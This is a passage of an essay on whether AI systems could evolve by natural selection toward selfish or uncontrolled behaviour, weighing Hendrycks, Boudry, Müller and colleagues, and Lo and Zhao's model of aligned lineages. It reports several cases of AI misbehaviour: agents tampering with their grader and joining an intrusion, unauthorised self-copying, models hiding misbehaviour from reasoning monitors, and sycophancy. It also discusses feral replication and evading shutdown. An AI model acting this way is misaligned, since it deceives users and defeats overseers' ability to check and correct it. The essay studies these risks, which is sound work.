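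In the second premise, "selfish" behaviour is behaviour that increases an agent's own propagation, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. Hendrycks compares an AI that must never break the law with one that must only avoid getting caught. The second has more options and should therefore do better. Whether it does depends on how often people discover its violations and how they respond. If each violation earns 10 extra units and customers discover one in ten, the advantage disappears once the agent loses 100 units per discovery.

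Natural selection can also favour altruism, for example between relatives or when both sides can return favours, so the second premise describes a tendency with exceptions. In the games described earlier, selection often favoured cooperation between pairs that met repeatedly but worked against it in large anonymous groups. Hendrycks argues that the mechanisms that favour altruism may fail between humans and AIs, partly because advanced AIs may eventually not need human help.

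### The domestication reply

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI evolution may meet the three conditions but deny that meeting them leads to selfishness. Dog breeding is also a competition in which only some animals leave descendants, but breeders have made dogs tamer. Developers likewise choose which AI systems to continue, and they may prefer docile, obedient and unaggressive ones.

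Boudry and Friederich use Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest Darwinian cases, small random changes accumulate and individuals inherit only from their parents. AI developers make large changes on purpose, with some understanding of the likely effects, and borrow ideas from competitors. Boudry and Friederich conclude that the more a process is directed by intelligent agents, the less it resembles the kind of evolution that produced aggressive animals.

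Borrowing may not weaken selection as much as Hendrycks's critics suggest. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics partly by copying genes from unrelated bacteria, so they don't have to wait for the right mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes how a language model could similarly find and incorporate code that helps it replicate. Foresight is a stronger objection, but it protects people only from effects that developers can predict or detect.

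*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives a different reason for reassurance. Living things must constantly maintain themselves, and evolution has given them drives that help them do so. Language models produce outputs for others and take their goals from users' prompts, so Heylighen sees no source for a drive towards self-preservation or dominance. The lack of such drives makes a deliberate struggle for power less likely, but selection can happen without them, as it did in the arithmetic markets, where the prompts had no drives and some still displaced the others.

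Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if superintelligent AIs "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision, natural selection could make them a grave danger.

### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026, Müller and colleagues argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that AI may soon meet such conditions. They call a system "evolvable" if its components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. Such a system could be dangerous without human-level intelligence, just as the rabies virus manipulates its hosts without any intelligence.

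Their main objection to the domestication analogy is that developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might help it escape human control, whereas farmers bred animals for traits such as milk or fur, which did not. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, explains that selection for intelligence could therefore increase both the ability of AI systems to deceive people and the probability that they do. This would be a correlated response, like the loss of accuracy in the market that charged only for tokens.

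Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a longer version of his commentary in PNAS, argues that AI systems don't inevitably become harder to control as they become more capable. Chess programs now far outplay grandmasters but are no harder to control than before. However, chess is a poor test because a chess program can only choose moves, whereas many agents can run code and use the internet. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, cite an evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in an intrusion into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One incident doesn't show that control declines as ability rises, but it involved actions that a chess program can't take.

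The two sides also disagree about what happens when control is decentralised. Müller and colleagues argue that anyone can cheaply copy and modify agent templates and models with public weights. Even if developers select for docility, platforms may then select for engagement or the ability to evade filters, and adversaries for offensive capability. Boudry replies that thousands of independent breeders also produced the many varieties of dogs and crops. In his view, an AI that an attacker selects for offensive use may be harmful, but its purpose still comes from the attacker. He adds that one dangerous type is less likely to dominate everywhere when breeders have different aims.

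That last argument works only if the breeders differ in whether they favor the trait in question. If most platforms reward flattery or engagement, thousands of separate decisions will favor the same traits. Tracing a harmful trait to human choices helps assign responsibility but does not make the trait less common.

Boudry also expects selection to work against deception, because developers retrain models that deceive people. Retraining can remove only the deception that developers find. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) stress that people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their behaviour, and that behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures.

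If an agent fails catastrophically once in a million tasks on average, a test of 10,000 tasks has a 99% chance of finding no failure. Selection based on that test would almost never distinguish the agent from one that never fails. Testers would need about 3 million tasks for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. If customers give the agent 100 million tasks, they can expect about 100 failures.

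Boudry accepts that testing by behaviour is risky, but points out that people bred dogs for millennia without understanding genetics. However, a fault can spread more widely in software, because every copy of a model may have it, while a dog with a rare defect affects only those around it.

Müller and colleagues also cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation. They regard this copying as a possible route to an ecosystem scenario, but not yet a result of evolution.

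### Precaution and escape

Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They want regulation to address the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion, because some experts consider the collapse of human society possible.

Boudry objects that precaution can also cause harm. He argues that opposition to nuclear power led to deaths from air pollution, and that resistance to genetically modified rice left children without enough vitamin A. But he allows for stronger precautions when a risk is both catastrophic and irreversible.

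This disagreement matters more for policies that would give up more of AI's benefits. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which would sacrifice few of AI's present benefits. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues make a broader demand for complete, centralised human control over AI "reproduction". That seems hard to reconcile with letting anyone download and modify a model's weights, so the lost benefits could be large.

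Imperfect control could also backfire once agents reproduce by themselves. If a defence deletes most of them, the survivors leave all the descendants, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. The argument does not apply in the same way to an agent that cannot copy itself, because whatever helped it evade a shutdown is passed on only if someone copies the agent.

Boudry expects even feral AIs to end up in an arms race with defenders rather than win outright, because parasites rarely exterminate their hosts and decades of computer viruses have not caused a catastrophe. But he and Friederich classify most computer viruses as only marginally Darwinian because they replicate without mutation. The history of computer viruses is therefore weak evidence about programs that keep evolving.

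### Does the danger depend on selfishness?

The title of Ramsey and Tao's 2026 paper in *Philosophy of Science*, *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*, rejects the focus on selfishness. Pilgrim and colleagues still include them among the researchers who warn that AI may evolve in uncontrolled ways.

The results of the arithmetic markets support separating the two questions. When the market charged for tokens, agents that gave useless answers spread, although none of them knew the payment rule or pursued its own interests. Hendrycks might call this result selfish because the agents spread at the customers' expense. Boudry ties deception to an evolved stake in the outcome, so he would probably not call these agents deceptive, though customers would still get the same wrong answers.

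Hendrycks's definition is so broad that it covers much of what selection can favour. To show that AI evolution is dangerous, researchers would need to identify which traits spread and how they affect people. Even a "domesticated" trait can be harmful. For example, Boudry acknowledges that commercial pressure has made AI systems sycophantic, meaning they flatter users or agree with them too readily.

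### The three conditions in deployment

Variation is the easiest condition to confirm. Developers offer models that behave differently, and customers add their own prompts, tools and memories.

Turnover is also easy to confirm, since developers withdraw old models and move customers to newer ones. But retirement selects among variants only if some traits help a model stay in use. If a developer retired every model after two years, retirement would determine how quickly models were replaced but not which traits became more common.

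The pace of selection depends on what agents inherit. Lo and Zhao count one cycle of training and deployment as an AI generation, and say it takes three months to a year. The earlier variant with a 10% advantage needed 23 steps of full replacement to grow from a tenth of the population to half. That would take about 6 to 23 years if each step is a cycle of training and deployment, or 23 days if companies replace all their prompts daily. Hendrycks expects AI that edits its own code to go through several generations in minutes.

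Descent is clearest among open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. If publishers name the models they fine-tuned or merged, observers can draw a derivation tree. Descent is harder to trace when a developer trains a new commercial model from scratch but reuses data and methods from the previous one. People can copy prompts and agent templates in seconds without leaving a record.

An agent can also change a great deal without passing anything on. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, a system in which an agent rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. This is learning within one agent, and the changes are inherited only when another agent starts with them.

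The third condition, differences in propagation, is the hardest to interpret. Some models clearly attract more users and derivatives than others, but an inherited trait may not be the reason. A model can also spread because it is cheap, is part of a popular product, or came out early and has had more time to acquire derivatives. Hendrycks uses Internet Explorer as an example of evolution outside biology, but it kept users partly because Microsoft prevented them from removing it and some websites required it.

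Pilgrim and colleagues observe that warnings about AI evolution have been largely abstract. Their experiment, which included a neutral control, showed that inherited prompts caused differences in spread. For deployed agents, it is still an assumption that inherited traits affect spread. The assumption is plausible because customers compare products and companies copy successful designs, but derivation trees and download counts alone cannot confirm it.

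A marketplace for agent templates could test the assumption directly by offering two versions of a template that differ only in how readily the agent agrees with its user, and showing each customer one of them at random. If customers kept and copied the more agreeable version more often, the trait would be the cause. The marketplace could repeat the test with the copies to see whether the trait survives editing.

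### Measurable thresholds

Rana and Singh want regulators to assess whether a deployed system contains a complete evolutionary loop, in addition to testing what the model can do. They list five properties:

- Replication: the system can create new instances of itself.
- Heredity: prompts, memories, tools, code or other parts persist in those instances.
- Variation: the system can rewrite, fine-tune, merge or otherwise modify these parts.
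- Selection: rewards, benchmarks, engagement, sales or the ability to evade controls affect which variants continue.
- Access: the system can reach resources such as browsers, cloud servers or robots.

They would link these assessments to release rules. Agents could not acquire cloud servers or deploy themselves without supervision. Every variant would have a signature that its developer could revoke and would have to pass shutdown tests under unfamiliar conditions.

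The proposal is more practical than a general warning, but most of its thresholds are prohibitions without numerical limits. The list also does not clearly separate breeding from uncontrolled evolution. The Darwin Gödel Machine has at least the first four properties in some form, although people set its benchmark and the rule for choosing parents. Regulators could add a measure of human control, such as the share of new agents that start without a person's approval. They could also measure how closely new agents resemble their parents and how much the number of descendants varies with a trait.

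### More computing capacity and competition for shares

The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. Growth on this scale can ease scarcity, so a company that needs more agents of one kind may not have to shut down others, and older models can stay in use longer.

Operators still have to decide which agents will use the new capacity. After 4.6-fold growth, 78% of all places are new, so the make-up of the population can change greatly even if nobody removes an agent. If a variant holds 10% of the original places and gets 20% of the new ones, its share rises to about 18%. A variant that only tripled its numbers would lose about a third of its share.

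Developers and users also compete for resources such as customers' money and people's time to check results, which may not grow as quickly as computing capacity. As the number of agents rises, each agent may receive less human attention.

### When selection favours helping people

Lo and Zhao use a model centred on human attention to ask whether dependence on people would lead selection to favour helpful AI. The model shows what selection would favour if deployed agents evolved, but it assumes turnover and inheritance, so it cannot show that they already do.

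In the model, an instance is a fixed amount of computing capacity, and a lineage is a group of instances that share an inherited policy. "Aligned" instances spend a fraction c of their resources on serving people, while "self-directed" ones spend everything on replication. In a normal generation, a self-directed instance leaves m descendants and an aligned one leaves m(1 − c).

In each generation, a shared failure also hits the whole lineage with probability p, for example because of a fault in its weights or a coordinated shutdown. People then restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. Each restored instance leaves h_H extra descendants. Instances can also recover without human help, which gives each of them h_A descendants.

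Alignment gives a lineage an advantage only if people favour the instances that helped them. If helpful AI makes society richer and people then support all AI more generously, self-directed lineages gain as much as aligned ones without spending resources on helping people, like free riders in a public goods game.

Natural selection then favours the lineage with the highest long-run growth rate. The share of aligned instances in that lineage is

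f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

where r = 2s − 1, with results below 0 counted as 0 and those above 1 as 1. The first term is the value of alignment as insurance against shared failures. The second subtracts the value of help that people give to self-directed instances by mistake, and the third subtracts the value of recovery without people.

Suppose that failures occur in 2% of generations and alignment uses 10% of an instance's resources. The formula then gives these results:

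| Accuracy of human restoration, s | Self-recovery relative to human restoration, h_A/h_H | Aligned share that selection favours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20% |
| 95% | 0% | 15% |
| 90% | 0% | 8% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 95% | 10% | 4% |
| 100% | 21% | 0% |

In the first row, a fully self-directed lineage, with no aligned instances, dies out at its first failure. A fully aligned lineage survives, but alignment slows its growth in every normal generation, so the mixed lineage outgrows it by about 5% per generation on average. The mixed lineage can take a long time to benefit from its aligned instances. In 36% of cases, no failure occurs for 50 generations, and by then a fully self-directed lineage has grown about 2.7 times as much as the mixed one.

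Rewards in normal times can work much better. If people also give favoured instances extra resources worth a fraction B of their normal output, selection favours full alignment whenever r·B is at least c. With 90% accuracy, and if full alignment reduces output by 10% (c = 0.1), a reward of 12.5% is enough.

### How the advantage disappears

Lineages may invest in their own recovery. With 95% accuracy, resource use of 10% and h_H equal to 1, each unit of resources spent on alignment brings 9 units of extra human restoration. If the same unit could produce more than 9 units of self-recovery, selection would favour independence, and alignment would drop to zero. The change is abrupt because both uses of resources protect a lineage in the same way, so selection favours whichever gives more recovery per unit.

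Growth in the AI population can have the same effect without any new technology, because it spreads human support over more instances. Suppose self-recovery starts at 5% of human restoration per instance, and people target their help perfectly. With the earlier values, selection favours an aligned share of 15%. If the population then grows 4.6-fold while people's total capacity to restore it stays the same, self-recovery rises to 23% of human restoration per instance and the favoured share falls to zero. If AI can keep growing without people, alignment eventually disappears permanently. Otherwise it may return, because later failures may shrink the population and make human support valuable again.

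People may also stop targeting their help, because evaluating AI takes effort and those who don't do it may get the same benefits. In the example without self-recovery, if some people target perfectly and the rest help at random, more than 71% must target before selection favours any alignment. Lo and Zhao treat targeting as an inherited trait that changes over human generations, but customers could stop checking much sooner to save money.

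The results also assume that instances of the same lineage act independently. Copies of one model might instead all make the same choice in a given generation, in which case a mixture would offer no protection. With perfect targeting and the same values for p and c, selection would then favour full alignment if self-recovery were below about 0.6% of human restoration, and no alignment above that level. The limit for independent instances is about 20%.

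Even if selection favours some alignment, that may not be enough to make AI beneficial to people. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity helps the human population grow and self-directed activity harms it. If the two effects are equally strong per instance, AI is beneficial overall only when more than half of its activity is aligned, far above the 20% in the table's best case. Below that threshold, a large enough AI population could cause human decline. But if AI cannot recover without people, human decline also weakens AI, which in the model prevents AI from eliminating humanity.

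Direct control cannot simply replace these incentives. Lo and Zhao find that penalties for self-directed behaviour must be strong enough to make it unprofitable, but if evaluation is imperfect, very strong penalties can make it more profitable to appear aligned or evade control. They cite an experiment in which developers penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. In Lo and Zhao's own model, even genuine alignment gradually erodes after restrictions end unless people continue to reward it.
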